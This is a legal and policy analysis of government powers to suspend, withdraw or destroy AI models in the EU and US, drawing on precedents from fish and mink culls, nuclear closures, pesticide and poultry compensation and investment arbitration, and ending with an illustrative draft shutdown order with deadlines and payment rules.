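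In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the European Union's AI Act and moved supervision of many of the best-known AI products from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office. The Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside very large online platforms. Anthropic's Claude app would normally belong to the first group, so a single national authority could not use the AI Act to order the app offline, but it could ask the AI Office to investigate.

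The Commission supervises the models themselves. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, it may "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission gained a faster power in July. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show an infringement. The regulation sets no maximum duration for such a ban.

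A developer could argue that the Commission lacked the power to create this measure. The regulation implements two provisions of the AI Act, which require the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluating models and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Under the EU treaties, an implementing regulation may fill in the details of a law but not add essential elements to it. The Commission would answer that Article 93 already lets it seek the withdrawal of a model, so the regulation only provides an urgent form of the same power. But a binding order before any proceedings have begun is a substantial addition to a power to make requests. An official who wants an order to withstand a challenge would do better to use Article 93 as soon as time allows.

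### Which powers are in force

The 2026 amendments postponed many duties but not the main enforcement powers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the AI Office can now enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Full powers over models on the market before August 2025 start only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Any leading model released in 2026 is already subject to enforcement.

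National authorities have fewer duties to enforce for now. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that most duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Article 79 requires a finding that a system breaks the Act, so until those dates authorities will mostly have to rely on the transparency rules and the prohibitions. The newest prohibition, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people, took effect on 2 December 2026.

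| Power | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National ban, withdrawal or recall (Article 79) | Systems that the AI Office does not supervise | In force, but most high-risk duties start in 2027 or 2028 |
| AI Office corrective measures (Article 75a) | Mainly systems built on the provider's own model | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Commission request to restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | General-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2026; a year later for models from before August 2025 |
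| Urgent interim measures | General-purpose models | In force since 10 August 2026, with a contestable legal basis |

The AI Office can also order a company to destroy a system. The amendments give it the corrective powers in the EU's general law on product safety checks, which include "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable" (European Union, 2024, consolidated text). But corrective action must be proportionate, and blocking European access normally ends the danger to the European market. It would therefore be hard to justify deleting weights that the developer keeps in the United States and uses elsewhere. If a company refuses to take corrective action, the authority's next step under the same law is withdrawal, recall or a ban. The law does not mention destruction at that stage.

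None of these provisions offers compensation. The AI Office can even charge a company that has broken the rules for the full cost of its supervision and enforcement.

### Ten working days, unless the matter is urgent

The main procedural safeguard is Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). An authority must give a company at least ten working days to respond before taking a measure against it. The authority must then state the exact grounds for the measure and promptly tell the company how to challenge it and by what date.

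If the matter is too urgent for a prior hearing, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The US Supreme Court required something similar in *Barry v. Barchi*, the horse-trainer case. Neither *Barchi* nor Article 18 sets a number of days for the later hearing. Article 18 also leaves the review to the authority that made the decision.

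Article 18 originally protected sellers of ordinary products. Article 79 applies it to corrective orders against AI systems, and the new Article 75d applies it to the AI Office. Article 94 extends it to developers of general-purpose models. According to the explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, these developers should have these rights in addition to any more specific ones.

Before the AI Office formally finds that a system breaks the rules, it must send the company preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering. A developer facing a fine over a general-purpose model has at least 21 days to respond to the findings, in no more than 50 pages. The developer can ask to see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings, and only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted documents. These rights come too late to help a developer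 under an urgent interim ban, who must rely on Article 18 and the Charter. When the regulation was still a draft, CCIA Europe, the European branch of the technology trade association, asked for stronger procedural fairness and rights of defence in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026).

If the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 had happened under these rules, officials could probably have justified acting the same day. Howard Lutnick's letter would still have breached Article 18 because it gave no reasons. The Commission would also have had to arrange a proper hearing soon after the first weekend and then reconsider the ban.

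A developer can challenge a Commission order in the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, normally within about two months, and can ask the court's president to suspend it. The test resembles the American test for a stay, though the developer needs only a plausible case on the merits. Financial loss rarely counts as irreparable harm unless it threatens the company's survival. In February 2024 ByteDance failed to get new duties under EU competition rules for large platforms suspended because it had not shown irreparable harm. National courts hear challenges to national orders and can refer questions of EU law to Luxembourg.

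### Diseased fish in Scotland

The closest European precedent for an order to destroy model weights comes from government orders to kill farmed fish during disease outbreaks. In August 1994 inspectors confirmed a contagious virus at a turbot farm on the Scottish island of Gigha, and the government ordered the farm to kill all its fish. The farm could sell fish that were large enough and looked healthy, but it had to destroy the younger ones. In 1998 a different disease struck salmon farms in western Scotland. Their owner, Hydro Seafood, estimated its losses from the government's orders at £14 million. The government had a long-standing policy of paying no compensation for measures against fish disease.

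A Scottish judge ruled for the turbot farm's owner, but on appeal the case went to Luxembourg. In the European Court of Justice's *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), the judges accepted that governments could order the destruction without paying. They gave several reasons:

- The measures were urgent and aimed to stop the disease from spreading.
- The owners kept their farms and could restock them sooner because the infected fish were gone.
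- Disease is a natural risk that anyone who farms animals accepts.
- Visibly sick fish had no market value, and nobody could establish the value of the others because they might fall ill later.

Lawmakers could choose to compensate farmers, the judges added, but no general principle of EU law obliged them to do so in every case.

A government would compare a model with a serious jailbreak to an infected fish. The developer keeps its business, can release a safer model, and knew that its safeguards might fail. But nobody could cure the fish, whereas Anthropic blocked Fable's jailbreak within weeks, and a repairable model keeps most of its value. A sealed model also cannot cause harm while officials wait. *Booker* is therefore good authority for refusing to pay for a suspension, but weaker authority for refusing to pay for a deletion. It was also decided before the Charter became binding in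 2009, so the judges did not have to apply Article 17's express promise of compensation.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany paid large sums to electricity companies after it twice changed the closing schedule for their nuclear plants. In 2002, after negotiations with the industry, it gave each plant a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce. In late 2010 a new government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, parliament reversed the extension and set a closing date for every plant, the last in 2022.

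In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law. It held that the closures were not an expropriation, because under the German constitution an expropriation requires the state to acquire the property for itself or someone else. The companies also had no right to payment for the extra years they had received in 2010, because a political decision had granted them and the companies had not earned them. But the law was unconstitutional in two respects. It left RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall unable to use all the electricity allowances promised in 2002, and it offered no compensation for investments that companies had made in reliance on the 2010 extension.

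Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but it never took effect. In September 2020 the court ruled that the violation continued. The law required companies to try to sell their unused allowances first, without knowing what terms they would have to accept to qualify for compensation. In March 2021 the government settled for about €2.43 billion, and the companies dropped their lawsuits. Vattenfall got €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million.

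An AI developer could argue from the German cases that a ban can require compensation even if the state acquires nothing, and that money invested after a specific official promise has more protection than money invested in the hope that the rules will stay the same. The AI Act makes such promises possible, because the Commission can accept a developer's safety commitments and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A developer that relied on that decision to train a larger model would have a decent claim if the Commission then banned the model without new evidence.

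Immediately after Fukushima, the authorities had also shut the oldest plants for three months while they reviewed safety. RWE challenged the order against its plant at Biblis and won in 2013, partly because officials had not heard the company before issuing it. E.ON complied with similar orders without contesting them. It later sought about €380 million in damages, but a court in Hanover rejected the claim in 2016 because E.ON should have challenged the orders when it received them. In Germany, a developer that obeys and negotiates, as Anthropic did in June 2026, may lose its right to damages.

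### The Danish mink cull

On 4 November 2020, Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that farmers had to kill all the country's mink, around 15 million animals. A mutated coronavirus had spread from mink to people, and health officials feared it might make vaccines less effective. The police phoned farmers to tell them to start.

The government had no legal power to order the killing of healthy mink outside the infected areas, and it admitted this within days. The food minister resigned on 18 November. Parliament supplied a legal basis in late December, after the animals had been killed.

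In January 2021 most parties in Denmark's parliament agreed on a compensation package worth between 15.6 and 18.8 billion kroner (roughly €2.1 billion to €2.5 billion). It covered ten years of lost earnings, the remaining value of buildings and equipment, and losses at businesses that depended on mink farming. Denmark's constitution requires full compensation for expropriation, and the government had ended the entire industry, including healthy farms. The Scottish fish farmers received nothing for infected stock, but they could resume farming.

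A commission of inquiry found in June 2022 that Frederiksen's statements at the press conference had been grossly misleading, but that she had not known the legal basis was missing. It judged that several senior civil servants, including the head of her department and the national police chief, had made serious errors. Parliament reprimanded Frederiksen, who remained in office.

The compensation package covered far more than the market value of the animals. Denmark could afford to be generous after an irreversible mistake, but a developer could not count on the same treatment, because politicians rather than a court decided the size of the package.

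### When the EU itself has to pay

If the Commission unlawfully bans a model, the developer can sue the EU for damages in Luxembourg. The developer must prove that the Commission committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, and that the breach directly caused the developer's loss.

The first requirement gives officials considerable room for error when they respond to uncertain risks. The French company Bergaderm went out of business after the Commission restricted a possibly carcinogenic ingredient in its sun oil. In *Bergaderm v. Commission* (2000), the Court of Justice rejected the company's claim for compensation because the Commission had not seriously breached the law.

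Schneider Electric met the first requirement but largely failed to meet the second. In 2001 the Commission blocked its takeover of Legrand, another French maker of electrical equipment, after Schneider had bought nearly all the shares. A court annulled the decision because the Commission had relied on an objection that it had not clearly put to Schneider beforehand. By then Schneider had agreed to sell Legrand. It claimed about €1.66 billion in damages.

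In *Commission v. Schneider Electric* (2009), the Court of Justice agreed that denying Schneider a proper chance to respond was a serious breach. But it refused compensation for the low sale price, because Schneider could have waited for the renewed review instead of completing the sale. The company recovered only the cost of taking part in that review, which the court later fixed at €50,000. A developer that responds to a European ban by withdrawing its model worldwide would have the same difficulty, since the Commission would say that the developer chose to give up its customers outside Europe.

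A damages claim is even harder to win if the EU acted lawfully. The Italian battery maker FIAMM had to pay heavy American duties when the United States retaliated against the EU's banana import rules, which had nothing to do with FIAMM's business. In *FIAMM v. Council and Commission* (2008), the Court of Justice held that EU law did not make the EU liable for lawful legislation, however unusual the damage. But it added that legislation could be unlawful if it restricted property rights so severely, without compensation, that it destroyed their substance. A developer would have to make that argument about the AI Act itself, and *Booker* shows how difficult that is.

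### Claims under investment treaties

Countries have signed thousands of treaties that protect each other's investors. Many let a foreign company take a government to arbitration, often at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. If the company wins, the arbitrators normally award it money and leave the government's measure in force.

A typical investment treaty requires the state to compensate investors for expropriation, including indirect expropriation, in which a measure destroys an investment's value without transferring the investment to anyone. Governments respond with the police-powers defence, under which a genuine, non-discriminatory and proportionate measure to protect the public is not an expropriation. Investors can also claim a breach of "fair and equitable treatment", which covers arbitrary decisions, serious procedural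 unfairness and broken official promises.

Arbitrators applied these rules in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016). In 2008 Uruguay limited each cigarette brand to a single version, which made Philip Morris withdraw seven of its 13 products. In 2009 it increased the size of health warnings from 50% to 80% of the pack. Philip Morris claimed about $22 million under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. The arbitrators rejected the claim and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs.

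The arbitrators found no expropriation because the business remained valuable and, in any case, both rules were a valid use of police powers. They also held that a trade mark lets its owner stop others from using it but gives no absolute right to use it in trade. Uruguay did not need its own scientific studies and could rely on evidence from the World Health Organization. One arbitrator dissented over the single-version rule, which he considered arbitrary and hardly any other country had tried.

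Governments that cite safety sometimes lose. *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003) arose after officials refused to renew a Spanish company's permit for a hazardous waste site near Hermosillo. The arbitrators concluded that local political opposition, rather than any serious danger from the site, had driven the decision, and they awarded the company about $5.5 million for expropriation. A developer challenging a ban would look for similar evidence that it was politically motivated.

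Arbitrators are often reluctant to second-guess local decisions, even when officials have physically destroyed property. Law360's *Tribunal Finds Jurisdiction, Rejects German Investor's 90M Euro Claim Against China* (2026) reports that a tribunal rejected an investor's claim over an eviction from state-owned land and the demolition of buildings there, and wrote that it was not a "municipal zoning" authority.

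### Huawei v. Sweden

The pending case most relevant to AI is a dispute over national security and technology between Sweden and Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. In October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator barred Huawei equipment from the country's new 5G networks and required operators to remove what they had already installed by 1 January 2025 (Tech Observer, *Chinese IT major Huawei drags Sweden to court over 5G ban*). Huawei lost in the Swedish courts and began arbitration in 2022 under the investment treaty between Sweden and China. It says that Sweden discriminated against it and seriously harmed a business that, according to its request for arbitration, it had built up over more than two decades.

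The arbitrators refused Sweden's request to decide its objections in a separate first stage because the objections overlapped too much with the main dispute, according to Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden's Request To Bifurcate Huawei's 5G Ban Claim* (2023). ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) records a hearing from 25 November to 5 December 2024. No award appears to have become public since. If Huawei wins, governments that exclude foreign AI models because of their origin will have to take treaty claims seriously. Such claims will look much less promising if Sweden wins on national security grounds.

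### Which AI developers could bring a claim

A developer can bring a treaty claim only if its home country has an investment treaty with the country that issued the order, which rules out most of the obvious claimants. Anthropic and OpenAI cannot use an investment treaty against their own government. The United States has no such treaty with the EU, France, Germany or Ireland. It has treaties with several central and eastern European countries, including Poland and Romania, but these would not cover an order from the European Commission because the EU is not a party to them.

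Chinese developers are better placed in Europe, since China has investment treaties with every EU country except Ireland. But they also need an investment in the country concerned, such as the offices, staff and equipment Huawei had in Sweden. A developer whose Polish customers connect to servers in China may have nothing in Poland that a treaty protects, and offering model weights for free download would be an even weaker basis for a claim.

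A French developer could not effectively use an investment treaty against Germany, because the Court of Justice has held since 2018 that arbitration between EU investors and EU governments conflicts with EU law. An investor's nationality can therefore matter a great deal. The Swedish Supreme Court's *In a case concerning the invalidity of an arbitral award* describes a ruling on a claim that five investors brought together against Poland. The award was invalid for the four from EU countries but remained valid for the fifth, from Switzerland.

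Some older treaties offer only limited access to arbitration. Investors try to get around this by invoking a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitles them to treatment as good as any other country's investors receive. Arbitrators disagree about whether such a clause covers arbitration rights. Wolters Kluwer's *Same but Different* reports that the Swedish Supreme Court accepted in June 2026 that it can cover them. The ruling could help some Chinese developers, particularly if the arbitration takes place in Sweden.

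A developer might also move its European business under a company in a country with a better treaty, but it would have to do so before a dispute was foreseeable. Philip Morris transferred its Australian business to a Hong Kong company after Australia announced plain cigarette packaging, and then sued under Hong Kong's treaty. In 2015 the arbitrators dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights. An AI developer that reorganised in response to the EU's new powers would invite the same objection, although a general risk of regulation is less specific than an announced ban.

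Few foreign developers could bring an investment treaty claim against the United States. It has no investment treaty with China, France or the United Kingdom. A South Korean developer with an American subsidiary could take the United States to arbitration under the two countries' free trade agreement. But the agreement lets each government take any measure it considers necessary for its essential security, and if the United States invoked that exception, the arbitrators would have to accept it.

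## Hearing deadlines and payment rules in other industries, and a shutdown order for AI built on them

Congress has given several federal agencies the power to stop a dangerous activity immediately. Most of the statutes granting this power settle questions that the June 2026 letter left open, such as how soon the owner gets a hearing and whether the government pays compensation. Their deadlines are a useful starting point for drafting an AI shutdown order, and the statutes' history includes some expensive mistakes.

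### Six emergency powers

| Power | Trigger | Notice | Hearing deadline | Who decides | Is the owner paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke an aviation certificate (49 U.S.C. § 44709) | Emergency in which air safety requires immediate effect | Reasons, but no chance to answer first | 48 hours to contest the emergency, ruling 5 days later; final decision 60 days after an appeal | National Transportation Safety Board | No provision |
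| Suspend a food facility (21 U.S.C. § 350d) | Reasonable probability that its food will cause serious harm or death | The order itself | Informal hearing within 2 business days | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No provision |
| Close a surface mine (30 U.S.C. §§ 1271, 1275) | Imminent danger to the public, or significant imminent environmental harm | Written, signed and specific order | Ruling on temporary relief within 5 days of a request; order expires after 30 days without a public hearing | Secretary of the Interior | No provision |
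| Make a nuclear order effective at once (10 C.F.R. § 2.202) | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation was wilful | Order with stated reasons | 20 days to demand a hearing; no fixed date for a ruling | Presiding officer, then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No provision |
| Suspend a pesticide in an emergency (7 U.S.C. §§ 136d, 136m) | Imminent hazard, with no time for a hearing | After the order | 5 days to request a hearing, which starts within 5 more | Head of the EPA | Users yes, manufacturers rarely |
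| Destroy diseased or exposed animals (7 U.S.C. § 8306) | Risk of spreading disease | Order to the owner | None | Secretary of Agriculture | Fair market value |

An owner whose statute has no payment clause can still bring a takings claim, but would face the same difficulties as Rose Acre.

### Fast review that nobody won

Under the U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020), a pilot or airline that appeals against the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can normally keep flying until the safety board decides. The FAA can prevent this by declaring an emergency. If the pilot or airline asks the board to review that declaration, the board has five days to rule. If it finds no emergency, they can fly again during the appeal.

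Congress added this quick review in 2000 because of Bob Hoover, a famous aerobatic pilot. FAA inspectors watched him at an air show in 1992 and reported two months later that he had flown badly and looked frail. The agency grounded him in 1993, although independent doctors and an FAA-appointed psychiatrist found him fit.

*The "Hoover Dam"*, an article on the aviation news site AVweb, examined the first 24 requests under the new law. None succeeded. Six failed on procedural grounds, such as a missed deadline or a missing copy of the order. In another case, the FAA had declared an emergency over flights that a charter pilot had made about 17 months earlier. The judge, William Fowler, ruled that an "emergency" could mean a serious situation, however old. He told AVweb that it would be "hard to think of any" circumstances that might justify a stay.

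The main problem was that Fowler had to assume everything the FAA alleged was true. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Petition for review of Administrator's determination of emergency* keeps that assumption but now directs judges to accept evidence, where appropriate, on whether immediate action was justified. Judges still rule without a hearing, and the pilot cannot appeal to the full board.

Those 24 cases are old, and some of the pilots may have been dangerous, but copying this standard for AI would be a serious mistake. In June 2026, Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether Fable's jailbreak gave attackers anything they could not get from other models. A reviewer who had to accept the government's account could not have settled that dispute, however quickly they ruled.

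### What the other statutes add

The food-safety provision in the U.S. Code has the shortest hearing deadline of the six. The hearing also covers what the company must do to reopen. If the suspension continues, the company submits a plan to correct the problem, which the FDA should review within 14 days or another period it chooses. Only the FDA's commissioner can order or lift a suspension.

The FDA first used this power in November 2012 against Sunland, a New Mexico peanut processor linked to a salmonella outbreak. Sunland later reopened but went bankrupt in 2013. A quick hearing is valuable, but a business may still fail if it has lost its customers' trust.

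The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* provision requires mine inspectors to describe the violation, the remedy and the part of the mine that must close. They can close only the part relevant to the danger. An AI statute could similarly require officials to suspend a model's hacking functions and leave its translation service running, if the developer can separate them.

A mine operator can reopen before the full hearing only if it shows that it will probably win and that reopening will not endanger the public. The U.S. Code's *Review by Secretary* provision also requires a local hearing on the request, and the whole process must fit within the five days the Supreme Court mentioned in *Hodel*. That deadline is demanding, but the operator must persuade the same department that closed the mine.

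Nuclear operators have the least protection against an order that takes effect immediately. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders* rule, an operator can argue that the order is based on "mere suspicion", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff must answer within five days. The presiding officer must rule "expeditiously" but cannot pause the order in the meantime. If the officer rules for the operator, the order still stays in force until the commission acts.

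The nuclear rule divides the burden of proof sensibly. The operator must first produce evidence against the order, and the staff must then persuade the presiding officer that they had adequate grounds for it. This split would suit AI cases, because the developer can test its own model but the government knows why it acted.

### Suspending a pesticide

Companies need an EPA registration, a kind of licence, to sell a pesticide. The EPA can suspend a registration while it decides whether to cancel it. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension*, it must usually warn the manufacturer first. If the manufacturer asks for a hearing, the hearing officer must make a recommendation within ten days after the evidence closes, and the head of the EPA then has seven days to decide. But the statute does not limit how long the parties can take to present evidence.

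In an emergency, the EPA can suspend the pesticide first and hold the same hearing afterwards. The emergency order lapses after 90 days unless the agency has started proceedings to cancel the registration. Officials therefore have to decide within that time whether to seek a permanent ban, although once they start proceedings, the suspension can continue throughout a long cancellation case.

The manufacturer can immediately ask a district court to pause an order issued before a hearing. The court can consider only whether the EPA acted arbitrarily or broke the required procedure. Other affected people can sue only if the manufacturer agrees. Under a similar rule for AI, Legion LegalTech would have needed Anthropic's consent to challenge the June order.

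In October 1986 the EPA used its emergency power to suspend dinoseb, a weedkiller it feared could cause birth defects. The order covered about 300 products. Four manufacturers asked for a hearing but withdrew their requests within two weeks, according to the Department of Justice, and the suspension became final on 30 October. Growers sued the following April. In January 1988 the Ninth Circuit invalidated the emergency suspension and confirmed that district courts could review such orders, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Love v. Thomas* (1988).

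Growers who needed the weedkiller waited about 15 months for the appeals court's ruling. Cancellation took even longer when manufacturers fought it. *Procedures for Regulation of Pesticides* (1993), by ACUS, the federal body that studies how agencies work, found that formal hearings had averaged more than 1,000 days. An AI statute with strict deadlines for the first week but none for the final decision could keep a model offline until it was obsolete.

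### Paying the owners of banned pesticides

From 1972 the EPA also had to compensate anyone left holding a pesticide that it had suspended and cancelled. According to EPA's *FIFRA Amendments of 1988* (1988), those who qualified included farmers, dealers and manufacturers, and the agency had to dispose of some of the stock at its own expense. Congress wanted to protect people who bought a registered product in good faith, especially farmers and dealers who built up large stocks before the growing season.

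The payments became a serious problem in the 1980s. *1988 FIFRA Amendments* (Ferguson and Gray, 1989) puts the claims over two groups of products, 2,4,5-T/silvex and ethylene dibromide (EDB), at more than $30 million, when the annual operating budget of the EPA's whole pesticide programme was about $60 million. The agency expected dinoseb to cost up to another $40 million. Either Ferguson or Gray worked for the pesticide industry's trade association and the other was a senior EPA lawyer, so neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate on the other's behalf.

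Representative Mike Synar told Congress that spending on EDB disposal was "irrevocably compromising" the EPA's efforts to find and suspend other unsafe pesticides. Ferguson and Gray also thought it important that the 1988 reform removed a possible reason for the EPA not to regulate aggressively.

Synar's complaint and the size of the claims are decent evidence that the payments diverted money, but weaker evidence that they kept the EPA from suspending particular pesticides. Neither shows that the agency left a particular pesticide on sale to save money. Most of the EDB and 2,4,5-T/silvex claims were eventually paid from outside the EPA's operating budget, and Congress had temporarily lifted the burden before 1988. The EPA also suspended dinoseb while the old payment rules still applied.

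Congress kept automatic payment for users but sharply cut it for everyone else. The U.S. Code's *Indemnities* provision now works as follows:

- Farmers and other end users receive payment from the Judgment Fund, a permanent federal fund for settling claims, rather than from the EPA's budget.
- Dealers must usually seek a refund from whoever sold them the pesticide. The seller can avoid this duty by giving written notice at the time of sale. The government pays only if a seller that gave no such notice is insolvent.
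- Manufacturers receive nothing unless Congress approves money specifically for them.

The payment depends on what the owner paid for the pesticide and cannot exceed its market value just before the notice of suspension. Under the general payment rule, a producer gets nothing if it knew its pesticide was too dangerous to register and kept making it without telling the EPA.

The EPA next used its emergency power almost 40 years later, on 6 August 2024, when it suspended DCPA, a weedkiller often sold as Dacthal, because exposure during pregnancy could harm unborn babies. It cancelled all DCPA registrations on 23 October. The manufacturer, AMVAC, had begun a programme to take back unopened stock and refund its owners.

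Users with remaining losses can apply to the EPA, which subtracts any refund they have received. The agency pays only for the product itself, not for transport or for crops that farmers lost because they could no longer use it. Anyone who accepts payment must give up future claims against the government over the emergency order.

The long gap before DCPA makes it less likely that compensation had been the main thing holding the EPA back, since removing most of the cost did not lead to frequent emergency suspensions. But the 1988 reform may also have left the EPA with fewer pesticides to suspend. It made companies complete the required safety tests much sooner, and Ferguson and Gray predicted that the cost of testing would lead companies to abandon many products.

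### Paying for culled poultry

The Department of Agriculture is more generous to farmers when it orders them to destroy poultry because of highly pathogenic avian influenza. It pays the birds' full market value, but nothing for birds the disease has already killed. The virus can kill most of a flock within days, so a farmer who delays reporting it may lose both the birds and the payment.

From February 2022 to the end of 2024, the department paid well over $1 billion in compensation during an outbreak that led to the loss of more than 100 million birds. Dozens of commercial farms were infected more than once. A farmer who expects full payment may spend less on keeping wild birds away from feed or making workers change their boots. But repeated infection does not prove carelessness, because wild ducks on a nearby lake may infect even a well-run farm more than once.

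The department has gradually attached more conditions to its payments. After an outbreak in 2014 and 2015 killed about 50 million birds, it began requiring larger producers to have a biosecurity plan. Under an interim rule issued in December 2024, farms that have already been infected must pass a biosecurity audit before restocking if they want compensation for a future outbreak. Some farms near an infected site must also pass an audit before bringing in more birds.

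In February 2025 the department announced up to $1 billion more to fight bird flu. It set aside up to $500 million for biosecurity and up to $400 million for affected farmers, with the rest for research on vaccines and treatments. It was trying to encourage precaution without making farmers afraid to report an infection.

An AI developer faces a similar choice when its own staff discover a dangerous flaw. If reporting the flaw could lead to months of suspension without compensation, the developer has a reason to stay quiet. But if the government covered every loss, the developer would have less reason to pay for good safeguards. A sensible scheme would require regular security audits and, like the pesticide law, refuse payment to a company that hid a known danger.

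The animal health statute is a poor model for settling disputes about value, because it makes the department's valuation final and bars courts from reviewing it. Chickens are actively traded, but developers rarely sell the weights of a leading model, so an official's estimate of their value could easily be wrong by hundreds of millions of dollars.

### A draft order for AI

The draft order below is illustrative and assumes that Congress has passed a statute authorising it. Its time limits come from the older statutes, with some changes because AI systems are faster to test and become obsolete sooner.

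| Stage | Time limit | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Halt and written findings | Immediate; a spoken order lapses after 12 hours unless officials confirm it in writing | Mine and food-facility closures |
| Unclassified evidence, with a summary of any secret evidence | 24 hours after the halt | *Ralls* and *Hesai* |
| Neutral review | Developer has 48 hours to ask for it; ruling within 5 days of the request | Aviation certificates |
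| Test of a proposed fix | 5 days after the developer submits it | Food-facility correction plans |
| Automatic expiry | 30 days, unless a court extends the order | Mine closures and *Freedman* |
| Sealed custody of weights | Begins within 24 hours of a separate finding; no deletion until 30 days after a final decision | Preservation duty in the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Final hearing and decision | 60 days after the halt | Aviation certificates |
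| Payment | Claim within 90 days of the final decision; offer 60 days later; arbitration within another 180 | Pesticide payments and *Monsanto* |

To order a shutdown, the official would have to show that the model was likely to cause death, serious injury or major damage before a normal hearing could take place. In the order, the official would name the dangerous functions, explain why a narrower restriction would not work, and list what the developer must fix. As with food facilities, only the head of the agency could sign the order, but the statute should name a deputy in case the head is unreachable.

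Writing proper findings may take several hours, so the draft allows officials to halt the model by phone first. The requirement to keep the order narrow also creates a safety risk, because attackers may find a way to use a function that officials thought was harmless.

The developer's security staff would receive the technical report, including the prompts that produced the dangerous behaviour. The report could leak, and even a careful summary of secret evidence may reveal its source. Officials could therefore withhold a particular item if they explained to the reviewer what harm disclosing it would cause. But withholding the whole report would make it harder for the developer to fix the model.

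**Neutral review.** The reviewer would work outside the agency that issued the order and get help from technical experts with no stake in the developer or its competitors. The experts could test the model on an isolated computer and compare it with other models. Unlike an aviation judge, the reviewer would not assume that the government's allegations were true. The nuclear rule's division of the burden of proof would apply. The reviewer could restore some functions while leaving others suspended.

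This stage poses the greatest safety risk, since a mistaken ruling could put a dangerous model back online. The draft would delay any restoration by 24 hours so that the government could ask a court for a stay. It may also be hard to find enough people with both technical knowledge and a security clearance.

Neutrality also raises a constitutional problem. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court limited Congress's power to stop the President from dismissing the head of an agency, and later decisions have weakened that protection further. A federal judge would be more independent than an official whom the President could dismiss, but probably slower and less expert.

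**Testing a fix.** If the developer trains a new filter, as Anthropic did in June, officials would have five days to test it and either restore the model or explain what still fails. This is shorter than the FDA's 14 days because officials can run many tests on a model at once and do not have to inspect a factory. They might still miss a jailbreak that takes weeks to find, so they could restore access gradually, starting with customers whose identity the developer has checked.

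**Expiry.** The order would expire after 30 days unless the government applied to a federal court by day 14 and proved that the danger continued. The court could extend the order by up to seven days if it needed more time to decide. Any longer extension would end on day 60. The statute should also forbid officials to reissue the order without new evidence, since they could otherwise use repeat orders to avoid the deadline.

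The expiry date creates pressure to decide, but an unsafe model could return to the public because a government lawyer missed a deadline. The pesticide statute's 90 days would reduce that risk, but they would take up about a quarter of the commercial life of an AI model that may sell well for only about a year.

**Custody.** A suspension would normally leave the weights with the developer. Officials could seal them only after finding a serious risk that someone would steal them or run the model despite the order. The developer would then encrypt every copy, and an independent custodian would hold the key. The developer's safety staff could still work on an isolated copy under supervision, because otherwise nobody could repair the model.

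Sealed weights are safer than weights on an ordinary server but less safe than deleted ones. A thief might obtain both a copy and the key, or a supervised employee might leak the model. Custody also costs money, and the 1988 pesticide reform offers a fair way to divide that cost, because it reimburses companies for storage costs caused by delays in approving their storage plans.

**Final hearing.** Both sides would call witnesses and cross-examine each other's experts before the reviewer made a final decision. Either side could appeal that decision to a court. The suspension would end if the reviewer had not decided by day 60. Sixty days is short for a case with secret intelligence and difficult technical evidence, so the government might sometimes lose a case it could have won with more time. A longer period would do similar harm to developers who should have won, because their systems would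 stay suspended for longer.

**Payment.** Under the draft, the government would pay market value for deleted weights, and for the lost value of a trade secret if officials gave a copy to someone else. It would also pay for documented losses from a suspension if the final decision found that officials had lacked adequate evidence. This is probably more than the Constitution requires, and it might encourage some developers to keep fighting after they have fixed their models.

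A developer that had hidden the danger or failed its security audits would receive nothing under the statute, though it could still bring a constitutional claim. Developers would have to refund customers for prepaid access they could not use, unless the contract clearly warned that there would be no refund. Customers who lost their own fine-tuned weights could claim compensation directly from the government.

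Compensation would come from the Judgment Fund, so one expensive case could not use up the agency's safety budget. But officials might take less care when their agency doesn't pay for their mistakes. Requiring the agency to report each payment to Congress, as the EPA must for some pesticide payments, would give them a little more reason to be careful.

The arbitration stage follows Musser, who would keep a lawsuit as a last resort and notes that the EPA oversaw the arbitration in *Monsanto*. That arbitration set what competitors paid to use Monsanto's data, so it is only an approximate model for payment by the government. The Supreme Court has treated the amount of just compensation as a question for judges since *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), so the statute should let a developer dissatisfied with the arbitration sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

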